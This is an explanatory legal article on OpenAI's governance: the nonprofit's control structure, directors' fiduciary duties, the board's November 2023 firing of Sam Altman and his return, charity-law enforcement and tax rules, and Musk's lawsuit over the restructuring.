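# Ann Lipton on OpenAI's nonprofit control, the 2023 board crisis and the public benefit corporation

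## Who is Ann Lipton, and who legally controlled OpenAI in 2023?

Ann Lipton is a professor of corporate law at the University of Colorado who studies how companies govern themselves and what their directors owe investors and society. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, is a hard case for her field. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation, which has no owners, must use its assets for its stated purpose, and may not distribute profits to insiders. In 2019 the nonprofit added a business that could take investors' money, and kept control of that business. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts how the nonprofit's board used that control to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, and how he returned four days later. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit corporation whose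 directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those its conduct affects, and a stated public benefit.

Delaware law mostly determines who had the power to do these things and for whose benefit they had to use it, because OpenAI, like most large American companies, incorporated there.

### Lipton's career and writing

Lipton practiced law before she became a professor. Her university biography, Colorado Law's *Ann Lipton*, lists clerkships with Justice David Souter of the US Supreme Court and Judge Edward Becker of the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, then more than ten years of litigation in New York, mainly for plaintiffs in securities and corporate cases. She also worked briefly for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock markets. According to her earlier profile, Tulane University's *Ann Lipton*, she joined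 Tulane's law school in 2015 after two years as a visitor at Duke. She moved to Colorado in 2025 and holds the Laurence W. DeMuth Chair there.

Several of her articles deal with the rights of shareholders and the people who exercise those rights for them. *Manufactured Consent* (2016) is about arbitration clauses in corporate charters and bylaws, and *Family Loyalty* (2017) is about how mutual funds vote the shares they hold. In 2019 she published *What We Talk About When We Talk About Shareholder Primacy*. Shareholder primacy is the view that directors should serve shareholders first. On their podcast, *Shareholder Primacy*, Lipton and the activist investor Mike Levin discuss proxy contests (fights for shareholders' votes), securities law and, more than once, Elon Musk. She also writes regularly for the Business Law Prof Blog.

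None of those articles is about OpenAI. One link between Lipton and the argument over AI companies is an acknowledgment in Fried (2026), which warns of the risks in giving an AI company's mission its own guardians. Fried, a Harvard law professor, thanks Lipton among the scholars who commented on the paper but does not say what Lipton's comments were. Her writing on Tesla is more useful, though it bears on OpenAI only by analogy, and she does not draw the analogy herself.

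In February 2024, less than three months after Altman's firing, Lipton examined a Delaware judge's decision to cancel Musk's 2018 Tesla pay package, then worth about $51 billion, in *The Bill Comes Due*. (The Delaware Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025.) The judge, Kathaleen McCormick, had treated Musk as Tesla's controlling shareholder, although he held only about 21% of the stock, because he had close personal ties to the directors and was seen as a "superstar CEO". Lipton thought this part of the ruling was open to challenge. She called Delaware's tests for control "very malleable", and she read an earlier state supreme court opinion as a hint that only the power to elect directors, and to approve or perhaps block transactions, should count. She did not doubt the facts, however, and called board oversight of Musk a "polite fiction".

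Delaware's legislature has since moved towards the formal test. Under a March 2025 amendment, a shareholder without a majority of the votes or the right to elect most of the board counts as controlling only with at least a third of the voting power and managerial authority. Musk's 21% would fall short. But practical power still matters after the amendment, and at OpenAI it is important to know both who had the votes and whom those people could realistically oppose.

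Lipton also argued in her post that the rules on boards help to professionalise large and powerful companies, which matters to people who own no stock, "though that's not something Delaware can formally acknowledge". Shareholder primacy therefore describes the law's doctrine better than its effects. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, had no shareholders, and its founding document named the public as its intended beneficiary.

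### The structure from the top down

The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., was at the top of the corporate structure. It was a public charity, exempt from federal income tax. Its board was self-perpetuating, meaning that the directors themselves elected and removed board members. Investors had no annual meeting at which to vote out directors they disliked, as shareholders in an ordinary company can try to do.

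The board had six members in early November 2023, so four made a majority. Fan and Nguyen list the members in a law review article on the governance of AI start-ups. Three worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

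Between this board and the business stood two more entities. The table gives the arrangement as OpenAI described it in 2023.

| Entity | Who owned it | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Inc. | Nobody | Governed the group through its board |
| OpenAI GP LLC | OpenAI, Inc., entirely | Managed the for-profit side on the nonprofit's behalf |
| A holding company | The nonprofit, employees and investors | Held the majority stake in the operating company |
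| OpenAI Global, LLC | The holding company, with Microsoft as minority investor | Ran the business |

The nonprofit's legal control depended mainly on the small company in the second row. The members of an LLC, or limited liability company, can decide by contract who manages it and who shares in its profits, and these need not be the same people. OpenAI gave management to the small company, which only the nonprofit owned. It could then sell outsiders claims on the profits without giving them any say in who managed the business.

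The capped-profit company, at the bottom of the structure, was OpenAI's for-profit arm from 2019 to 2025. It limited investors' returns and owed the excess to the nonprofit. It began as a limited partnership called OpenAI LP, and by 2023 the operating business sat in OpenAI Global, LLC. The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million in 2019 could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI said it expected lower multiples in later rounds. The 100-times cap was too high to constrain anyone in 2023, and it affected only how profits would be divided if the company had almost unprecedented success, not who controlled it.

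Microsoft was by far the largest outside investor. Fast Company Middle East put its investment at $13 billion and its share of the for-profit subsidiary at 49%, and noted that investors were not entitled to board seats. OpenAI's own diagram described Microsoft's stake more precisely as a "minority economic interest", a claim on profits with no vote on management. OpenAI also limited Microsoft's licence to technology short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The nonprofit's board alone would decide when the company had reached that point.

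OpenAI had some protections against conflicts of interest on its board. Only a minority of directors could have financial stakes in the for-profit company, according to a *Wired* article that AIPressRoom reposted as *How OpenAI’s Bizarre Structure Gave 4 People the Power*. When OpenAI announced the structure in 2019, it also said that only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman held no shares directly but had a small indirect interest through an investment fund.

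By the formal test, the nonprofit's board clearly controlled OpenAI in 2023. Microsoft did not, and neither did Altman, whose only formal power over the board that employed him was his one vote in six. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024) states the general rule for corporations, which is that the board is legally responsible for the business and the chief executive acts as its delegate. By the practical test, the board's control looks much weaker. In *Profit or Purpose?*, a Chicago Booth podcast episode about the restructuring, the discussion of Altman's return includes the judgement that the board "ultimately was toothless".

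### The mission clause and the Charter

Two documents, the certificate of incorporation and the OpenAI Charter, express OpenAI's purpose, and press coverage often confuses them. The terminology adds to the confusion because corporate lawyers commonly call a certificate of incorporation "the charter".

The mission clause is the statement of purpose in a corporation's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document. OpenAI's first version, from 2015, referred to funding research, development and distribution of AI technology, and making that technology open source where applicable. The version in force in 2023 gave the purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware from legal scholars, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, concludes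 from that wording that building AGI is not OpenAI's mission, even though OpenAI is trying to build it. A board that slowed or even stopped the company's own work on AGI could therefore still be pursuing the stated purpose, if it honestly judged that humanity would be better off.

The OpenAI Charter is a policy statement that the company published on its website in 2018. It contains the line "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", which *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes beside the slogans of OpenAI's rivals. It also contains a promise, more specific than anything in the mission clause, to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-minded project that comes close to building AGI first.

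The Charter is also less binding than the nonprofit's legal purpose. A company can revise a policy statement whenever it likes, but a nonprofit's board can change its purpose only by following the procedures in the bylaws and state law, which typically require notice to regulators, according to *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*. Still, the Charter was more than publicity. When OpenAI created its partnership in 2019, it announced that the partnership's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the Charter's aims, a passage that the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) quotes in its analysis of the crisis. OpenAI later wrote the Charter's principles into its agreement with investors, which gave contractual force to a document that had little legal force of its own.

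### What the directors owed, and to whom

Directors have fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with care and loyalty for the corporation and those it serves. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and deliberate before they decide, and Delaware courts will generally find a breach only if they were grossly negligent. Under the duty of loyalty, directors must act in good faith for the corporation and may not use their position to enrich themselves at its expense.

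Nonprofit directors owe these duties too. Foley & Lardner note that Delaware's general corporation statute applies largely unchanged to nonprofits, and cite *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 ruling about a charitable foundation. The Delaware Supreme Court judged the foundation's directors by standards drawn from business cases, which give directors a lot of discretion. But it also held that because the foundation had a limited charitable purpose, the people in control of it had "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". A charity's directors are not free to drop its purpose the way directors of an ordinary company may drop one line of business for a more profitable one.

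OpenAI's directors owed their duties to the nonprofit corporation and its purpose. During the crisis, Fortune (2023) reported that the board answered to "none other than all of mankind", which fairly paraphrases the Charter but describes the law poorly. Humanity was the intended beneficiary of the nonprofit's purpose, but that alone did not mean the directors owed individual members of the public a duty enforceable in court. A separate body of law determines who can enforce the purpose.

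### What the investors had agreed to

The investors had put their money into a company below the nonprofit, where different law applied. By default, the managers of a Delaware LLC owe its members duties of care and loyalty much like those of corporate directors. In *USACafes*, a 1991 case about a partnership that a corporation managed, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that the corporation's directors could owe duties directly to the partnership's investors. Without an agreement to the contrary, OpenAI's investors might have argued that the nonprofit's directors, who controlled the manager of the business, owed duties to them as well.

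Delaware's LLC statute allows an operating agreement, the contract that governs an LLC, to expand, restrict or eliminate fiduciary duties, and its limited partnership statute contains the same rule. The only protection the agreement must keep is the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which courts use to stop a party from defeating the bargain in ways the parties did not foresee. Corporations have much less freedom. A Delaware corporation may excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty. OpenAI placed its investors in a partnership and then an LLC, which let it offer them terms that an ordinary corporation could not have offered its shareholders.

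In a notice from the operating agreement, which it reproduced on its website, OpenAI told investors that the duty to the mission and to the Charter's principles took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. It warned that the company "may never make a profit" and had no obligation to do so. It advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know what role money would play in a world with AGI. The follow-up letter from Not for Private Gain (2025) describes the agreement as placing a primary duty to the mission on the people who ran the LLC.

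The notice ranked the mission above profit, but it did not by itself abolish every duty to investors. For most purposes the ranking would have been enough, since an investor who sued because the board had put safety ahead of revenue would have been objecting to something the contract had announced. An investor who could show that managers had enriched themselves would have had a better case, because self-enrichment serves neither the mission nor the investors. The outcome would have depended on how much of the duty of loyalty the rest of the agreement preserved.

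## Could the board lawfully fire Sam Altman, and why did he return?

The board almost certainly had the legal power to fire Altman, and nobody outside it had a good claim to reverse the decision. He came back because nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft had offered them jobs.

### The events of 17 to 22 November 2023

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors (Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner) dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. The only reason given in their public statement, which Fan and Nguyen quote, was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The four had met without Brockman, the board's chair, whom they also removed from the board. He resigned as president the same day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya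 Nadella, learned of the firing a minute before the public did, according to *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023). On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, and Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of about 750 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and brought both men back. Late on 21 November, California time, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Its members were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only previous director to stay.

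### The board's power to dismiss him

A board can ordinarily dismiss a chief executive at any time, with or without good reason. The company may owe severance under an employment contract, but courts do not normally force a company to keep a chief executive its board has fired. The four directors did not need anyone else's approval. Karen Brenner of New York University's business school told Confino that the board "can essentially take decisions unilaterally".

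The directors' procedure was easier to challenge. A Delaware board can act without meeting only if every director consents, so the four had to hold a meeting. Delaware courts have treated decisions at special meetings as void when a director who was entitled to notice did not get it. Brockman said publicly that he had not known about the meeting. If OpenAI's bylaws entitled him to notice, he had a technical objection, but the four directors could have called another meeting, with notice, and voted the same way.

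Deception is also a weak ground for undoing a dismissal. In *Klaassen v. Allegro* (2014), a founder argued that the other directors had tricked him about the meeting at which they dismissed him as chief executive. The Delaware Supreme Court let the dismissal stand, holding that such deception makes a decision voidable rather than void and that the founder had accepted the result through his later conduct.

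A court hearing a challenge to the decision itself would have applied the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith, and in the honest belief that they were serving the corporation. Under this rule, courts don't judge whether a decision was wise. Directors have to justify the decision on its merits only if the challenger first shows that they had a personal interest in the outcome, acted in bad faith, or were grossly negligent in informing themselves.

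A challenger would have had difficulty showing that the directors were self-interested. Sutskever owned equity in the business and stood to lose money if it collapsed. D'Angelo's company, Quora, ran a chatbot service called Poe that partly competed with OpenAI, so a challenger could have alleged a conflict. But one conflicted director does not usually defeat the presumption unless that director controlled the others or hid the conflict from them.

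Gross negligence was a stronger argument against the board. The classic case is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), in which the Delaware Supreme Court found directors liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, without seeing any written analysis. OpenAI's directors had at least discussed Altman for weeks, but they had not investigated fully and seem to have made no serious plan for what would follow his firing.

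Nonprofit directors have a special duty to the organisation's purpose, which some lawyers call a duty of obedience. Mark Franco, a lawyer whose comments Rimon (2026) summarises, lists it alongside the duties of care and loyalty, and says nonprofit boards generally have broad discretion over who leads the organisation. The board of an ordinary company would struggle to explain a decision that put almost the whole workforce at risk. Because of this duty, OpenAI's board could answer that its purpose was safe and beneficial AI and that the business was only a means to it.

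### Who could have challenged the decision

Investors could not vote the directors out, so their remaining option was to sue. By Monday 20 November, some venture capital firms were exploring a lawsuit, two sources told Fortune (2023). To win, they would have had to overcome an operating agreement that put the mission ahead of profit, and then the business judgment rule. Paul Weitzel, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, said in a Reuters report published by Carrier Management (2023) that investors would have a "weak case" even if they found a way to sue.

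The investors' best argument was probably that they had agreed to put safety ahead of profit, but not to let the directors wreck the business over a personal falling-out. The natural legal basis for that argument would have been the implied covenant of good faith. But the covenant would probably not have helped, because any investor could have foreseen that a board might fire its chief executive.

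Microsoft's position as an investor was no better. The legal experts in *Few ways to force OpenAI governance changes* (Godoy, 2023) did not count Nadella among the few people who could force the board to change. Microsoft could have sued OpenAI for breaching their commercial contracts, but those contracts did not entitle it to choose OpenAI's chief executive. Nadella called for changes to the board and told Bloomberg that "surprises are bad", but he had no legal power to force those changes.

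Employees had a right to their pay and to whatever their equity agreements promised. They had no right to choose the chief executive or the directors, and they made no legal claim in their letter. But they were free to quit and go straight to Microsoft, because California, where OpenAI is based, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

Directors have more rights than any of these groups. Alexander Reid, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told Godoy that directors can sue one another for failing in their duties, either directly or on the organisation's behalf. Such cases usually involve suspicious spending or pay. Godoy concluded that Sutskever might be the only person outside government who could formally challenge the decision, although he had voted for it.

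That conclusion probably doesn't apply to Altman and Brockman. Section 225 of Delaware's corporation statute allows directors, and officers whose title to office is in dispute, to ask the Court of Chancery whether a removal was valid. The founder in *Klaassen* used this procedure. But the court would have decided only who validly held office, and if the vote was defective, the four directors could have voted again.

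State attorneys general had the most power. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of charities such as OpenAI's nonprofit, as WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* explains. California's also has authority because OpenAI does business and holds assets there, according to ProMarket. Reid said attorneys general can do anything from changing a nonprofit's leaders to closing it, usually after finding fraud or illegal conflicts of interest. In 2016 the trust that controls Hershey agreed to replace some board members after Pennsylvania's attorney general challenged the trust's spending.

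Nobody had shown anything comparable at OpenAI. An attorney general's job is to protect the charitable purpose, not investors' returns or the staff's choice of leader. Four directors who fired a chief executive they believed was misleading them were not obviously acting against that purpose.

### Pressure without a legal right

The staff letter worked because a nonprofit that wants to build advanced AI needs people who can build it. The letter also accused the board of telling OpenAI's leaders that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine thought the board was right in principle. In his column *OpenAI*, written the day after the letter, he pointed out that the organisation is supposed to build AGI only if it is safe, and otherwise to stop and even destroy the work. He argued that only the board could make that decision, because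 the staff wanted to do the research and would be "too conflicted to destroy it".

The staff also had a financial conflict. Employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and a collapse would have ended the sale. The board had told them almost nothing about its reasons. Many of the 700 who signed may have believed that the board had misjudged the mission, but their signatures are weak evidence that it had. Toner later said that employees heard the choice as one between Altman's return and the end of the company.

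Microsoft's job offers made the threat to leave credible. The team could move together to a company that already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it. Without the offers, 700 people would have had to find new employers and would probably have split up across several companies. Nadella told Bloomberg that anyone at OpenAI who wanted to leave should come to Microsoft.

Microsoft could also have put direct pressure on OpenAI, which ran on its computers. Confino called withholding them Microsoft's "even bigger trump card". Musk's later complaint against OpenAI, which HackerNoon reposted, alleges that Microsoft had so far paid only a fraction of the $13 billion it had promised. The complaint also quotes Nadella as saying of OpenAI, "We are below them, above them, around them." Whether Microsoft could lawfully have held back money or computing would have depended on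 its contracts.

Even a board that cared only about the mission had a reason to settle. If the directors had refused to resign, OpenAI would have kept its board, its name and its legal control over the technology, but it would have lost most of the people who understood that technology to a company with no duty to the mission. Levine also argued that destroying OpenAI was unlikely to prevent dangerous AI when competitors would "gleefully hire the staff".

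### What legal control was worth

Levine thought the board had the law on its side. Willison (2023) quotes his hypothetical in which OpenAI builds a superintelligence, pays investors their capped return and sends them away, and they have "no legal recourse" because they accepted those terms. But Levine argued that this legal position had become nearly worthless in November 2023. The board had all the governance rights and the investors had none, he wrote, "But they have the money" (quoted in Aspan, 2023, *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash*). If everyone left to join Altman at Microsoft, he asked, "what is the point of continuing to control OpenAI?"

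Microsoft mattered more than the venture capital firms because it could employ OpenAI's staff and supply the computing. The venture capital firms had money too, but on their own they could do little more than complain and consult lawyers. It is therefore slightly misleading to say that "the money" beat the board. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* is more exact in crediting Altman's return to a "powerful investor-supplier" together with an "irreplaceable labor force".

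Levine's argument depends on the same gap between legal and practical power that Lipton described at Tesla. Musk influenced Tesla's board through directors with close ties to him, whereas OpenAI's directors stood up to their chief executive and people outside the boardroom then defeated them. More independent directors might have changed the outcome at Tesla, but they would have done little for OpenAI, where three of the four directors who voted to fire Altman did not work for the company.

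### Whether the directors did their duty

The case for the directors starts with their duty to monitor the chief executive, however valuable that person is. The CLS Blue Sky Blog stresses this duty in its lessons from the crisis, and a board cannot fulfil it if it does not trust what the chief executive tells it. Skeet (2023) also defends the decision in *OpenAI’s board might have been dysfunctional–but they made the right choice*. Tufts University's Digital Planet argues instead that the board could reasonably ask whether OpenAI had released ChatGPT with enough safeguards. This defence is weaker because the directors had not given safety as their reason, and the company told employees that weekend that the firing had nothing to do with its safety practices.

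Critics focus on the consequences of the firing and the process behind it. Evan Epstein, who teaches law at UC Law San Francisco, told Fortune (2023) that "bad governance can destroy a company". In *Sam Altman, OpenAI, and The Importance of Corporate Governance*, Trautman and Foster (2025) stress that the directors risked losing hundreds of skilled employees and disrupted billions of dollars in value. This is strong criticism of the board's judgement but a much weaker legal claim, because directors can be badly wrong about the results of a decision without being grossly negligent in making it.

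The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report. WilmerHale attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. They had expected to ease management problems and "did not anticipate" that firing Altman would destabilise the company, according to a passage quoted in *The AI & Legal Update #1* (Ziniti, 2024).

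WilmerHale worked for a board that had taken office as part of Altman's return, so there is reason to be cautious about the findings in his favour. The finding that the old board acted within its discretion is easier to trust, because the new board had no obvious reason to want it.

More evidence came out in Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring, which he lost in May 2026. Former directors testified that Altman had misled them (Fortune, 2026). Sutskever had already said in an October 2025 deposition that he wrote a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct for the independent directors, relying heavily on material from Murati without checking much of it himself. The memo helps the directors against a charge of gross negligence, because it shows they had detailed accusations from a senior colleague who worked with Altman. Sutskever's limited checking also supports WilmerHale's criticism that nobody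 had tested those accusations.

Murati, an officer but never a director, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no. Altman said, "I feel badly for the misunderstandings" with the board, according to courtroom notes by Lopatto (2026).

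According to other testimony at the trial, bad legal advice was to blame for the firing. The specialists cited in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was the more likely cause. Better lawyers might have insisted on notice to Brockman and a proper inquiry, but the directors would still have had to persuade the staff to stay.

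## Who can make a nonprofit keep to its mission?

State attorneys general and the nonprofit's own directors can enforce its purpose, but it is much less clear who else can. In a Delaware company, stockholders can sue the directors on the company's behalf, so someone nearly always has the right to sue. A shareholder with nine shares started the Tesla pay case that Lipton analysed in 2024. OpenAI's nonprofit had no stockholders. Musk gave it about $38 million in its early years and spent more than two years in court trying to enforce what he said were the terms of those gifts. He persuaded a federal judge that a donor could sue, but lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late.

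### How a mission clause binds directors

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the source of charity directors' "special duty" to their charity's purpose, arose from a family quarrel. Fred Kirby ran a foundation that his grandfather had endowed. For eleven years he was its only member, with sole power to elect directors, although the certificate of incorporation required at least three members. He then secretly made his wife and four children members, and together they voted his siblings off the board. Before that, Fred and his three siblings had approved swapping the foundation's shares in Alleghany, a company Fred chaired, for American Express shares that Alleghany owned. All four siblings also held Alleghany stock themselves.

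Delaware's attorney general wanted the court to hold the directors to trust law, which almost completely forbids trustees from making deals in which they have a personal interest. The court refused, reasoning that a founder who endows a charitable corporation instead of a trust has chosen the more flexible rules of corporate law. Those rules let directors with a conflict go ahead if independent colleagues approve the deal, or if they can prove in court that it was entirely fair. The judges found the swap fair and left Fred in charge.

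The mission clause still made any action that posed a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the foundation's charitable goals ultra vires, meaning beyond the corporation's legal powers. But on matters of judgement, the judges gave charity directors the same deference as business directors. This leaves OpenAI's directors a lot of room, because they could plausibly defend almost any decision about when to release a model or how much to spend on safety as good for humanity.

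The clause is more useful when directors give up assets or control, because a court can ask what the charity received and who gained. In 2019, for example, OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property to the capped-profit company it had created, according to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's January order in *Musk v. Altman* (2026).

Even a clear breach may have no consequences if nobody sues in time. The Delaware judges thought a prompt suit would have forced Fred to appoint the missing members. By the time his siblings went to court, he had filled the places with his own family.

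### When a charity may change its purpose

Directors can amend a charity's certificate, but they can't freely redirect assets the charity already holds for the old purpose. As ProMarket explains, that requires a court's permission, and the state attorney general must take part in the case. Courts traditionally give permission under a doctrine called cy pres (roughly, "as near as possible") when the original purpose has become illegal, impossible or impracticable, as it clearly has for a charity founded to treat a disease that no longer exists. The court then chooses a substitute purpose close to the original.

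In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business and leave the nonprofit to make grants. Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, two specialists in nonprofit law, argued in *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) that the conditions for abandoning a charitable purpose had probably not been met. Working towards safe AGI had certainly not become impossible, and few charities were better placed to do it.

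OpenAI's best reply was that control was only ever a means to its purpose, and that a board may change the means. The mission clause supports this reply because it does not mention control. In ProMarket's analysis, the nonprofit's main purpose was instead to control how OpenAI developed AI. Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress supports the critics, because he said the company's structure kept it focused on its mission. No court settled the point. In May 2025, after talks with the two attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

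### The tax rule on control

Federal tax law gives charities a separate reason to keep control. A tax-exempt charity must serve charitable purposes and may benefit private interests only incidentally. If it puts its assets into a partnership or LLC with investors, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) generally treats the venture's activities as the charity's own.

In a 1998 ruling on hospitals, the IRS used two invented examples to explain how it applies this rule. In the example it approved, the charity chose three of the venture's five directors, and the governing documents put the community's health ahead of profit. In the one it rejected, the charity and its for-profit partner each chose three of the six directors, and the documents didn't put the community's health first. In a 2003 case about the Texas hospital group St. David's, a federal appeals court considered control in practice as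 well as on paper. It held that a charity can lose its exemption if it cedes control to its partner, even if the venture does good work.

On paper, OpenAI's structure before 2025 looked like the approved example, since the nonprofit controlled the management and investors had agreed that the mission ranked above profit. Effective control is harder to judge after November 2023. In his first suit, Musk questioned whether Microsoft's part in the change of directors had broken nonprofit law. The question is fair, but a partner that helps force out a board once does not necessarily control the venture afterward.

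The tax rule protects nonprofit control only while the charity stays in the venture, and it can also give the charity a reason to leave. A charity that runs a hugely profitable business for investors risks losing its tax exemption. It can reduce that risk by limiting what the investors get or by giving up the business. Gonzalez Rogers's order describes restructuring plans that Altman shared with Microsoft in February 2022, which aimed in part to remove the nonprofit from formal control "to mitigate private benefit risk".

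Chan Loui, Horwitz and Ellen Aprill, another nonprofit law specialist, argue that control protects the mission only if directors use it that way. The tax test mostly concerns who holds power, so a board could pass it while approving everything management proposed. Still, an 80,000 Hours interview with Chan Loui suggests that control of OpenAI could be "priceless" to the nonprofit's mission, which is plausible because directors with good intentions can do little without power. But most of the directors who used that power against Altman in 2023 lost their seats, so their successors have good reason to be cautious. When OpenAI promised in 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?* concluded that the promise's value depended entirely on how OpenAI carried it out.

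### Who has standing

Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. Attorneys general have the broadest standing. Besides replacing a charity's leaders, they can seek to undo its transactions and recover its assets. Under *Oberly*, Delaware's attorney general effectively ratifies a conflicted deal on the beneficiaries' behalf by not challenging it. The office also deals with very small matters. In a case the Delaware Courts (2026) decided in April, it objected to the date when a foundation's sole director claimed to have taken office.

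Money and politics limit what attorneys general do. In *Oberly*, Delaware's attorney general complained that beneficiaries should not have to depend on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The court replied that Delaware law gave the job to that official. In *Judge plants a legal time bomb under OpenAI*, Chan Loui says a judge who thought an attorney general was holding back for political reasons could appoint a "special interest party" to represent the public.

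Directors are usually the only other people who can sue over a charity's purpose, according to Brakman Reiser (2024), in *Does Elon Musk's Lawsuit Against OpenAI Have Merit*. They have the best information, but a self-perpetuating board can remove a troublesome colleague. Potter Anderson's *Bishop Gassis v. Corkery* summarises a 2014 Delaware case in which a bishop sued after his fellow directors removed him from the board of a Sudanese relief charity. He questioned whether three of the eight directors had validly held their seats, but he lost. California gives dissenting directors more protection, as its supreme court ruled in 2023 that directors who sue and then lose their seats can continue the case.

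The IRS can revoke a charity's exemption or tax insiders who have taken excessive benefits. Only the IRS can enforce federal charity law, as Benjamin Leff points out in ProMarket, so a donor or rival can't sue over an exemption that looks undeserved. Revocation is a poor way to protect a mission because it punishes the charity for its directors' misconduct. Still, Luís Calderón Gómez, a tax scholar at Yeshiva University, told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI should worry more about the government's view of its conversion than about Musk's lawsuit. Fortune also noted that Musk's close ally Donald Trump was about to take over the federal government. A government with that power could also use charity law to help a friend's business.

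Members of the public generally have no standing to sue, even when the charity exists to benefit all of humanity. California's attorney general can authorise a private person to sue on the state's behalf. Otherwise, outsiders can only try to persuade the judge or those who do have standing. Former OpenAI employees did this by filing a brief in Musk's case through the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, according to The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*.

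Under the traditional rule, donors lose control of a gift once they have made it, and only the state can police its use. The Philanthropy Roundtable complains in *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* that donors often can't enforce even a written gift agreement, and it is promoting a model law to change that.

### Musk's case against OpenAI

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, claiming that his early correspondence with Altman amounted to a binding "founding agreement". He dropped that suit in June and filed a new one in federal court in August. His main argument became that his donations had created a charitable trust, a legal relationship in which property must be held for a specific charitable purpose. He said he had donated on the condition that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and be open source.

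In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on. She considered it a toss-up whether a trust existed, which is not enough for a preliminary injunction. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction* argues that granting one would have been very surprising, because both the facts and the law must clearly favour the plaintiff. OpenAI still had a serious problem, because she also wrote that if there was a trust, "the balance of equities would certainly tip toward plaintiffs" (Fortune, 2025).

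Her order of 15 January 2026 sent the case to trial. OpenAI had argued that donors can't enforce charitable trusts, and that Musk had given up his rights by donating through intermediaries. These were mostly donor-advised funds, accounts whose sponsors legally own the money but normally follow the donor's advice. Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments. Since 1964, California's supreme court had allowed people with a "special interest" in a charity to sue, and an appeals court had let a donor sue over a professorship at UCLA in 2005. The current *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential summary of American trust law, also lists the person who created a trust among those who may enforce it. The intermediaries, meanwhile, had passed on the money as Musk advised.

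She applied California law, although OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, because the company operated and held its charitable assets in California. This probably helped Musk. A Delaware judge might have been less willing to find that a trust existed, because *Oberly* treats a donation that founds a charitable corporation as an outright gift for its corporate purposes.

Whether Musk had attached conditions to his donations was a question for trial. Under the *Restatement*, a gift to a charity can create a trust if it is for a specific purpose, such as medical research, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. Musk testified in April that no contract governed his donation and that he had relied on OpenAI's founding mission and certificate. "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," he said, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI*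 (2026). A trust doesn't require a contract, so the admission didn't defeat his claim, but it made his donations sound more like general support.

Musk's most striking evidence was a set of private notes by Brockman. In November 2017, after he and Altman had reassured Musk about the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". The notes are stronger evidence of dishonesty than of the terms of gifts Musk had already made. They would have mattered most to his fraud claims, which he dropped just before trial, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

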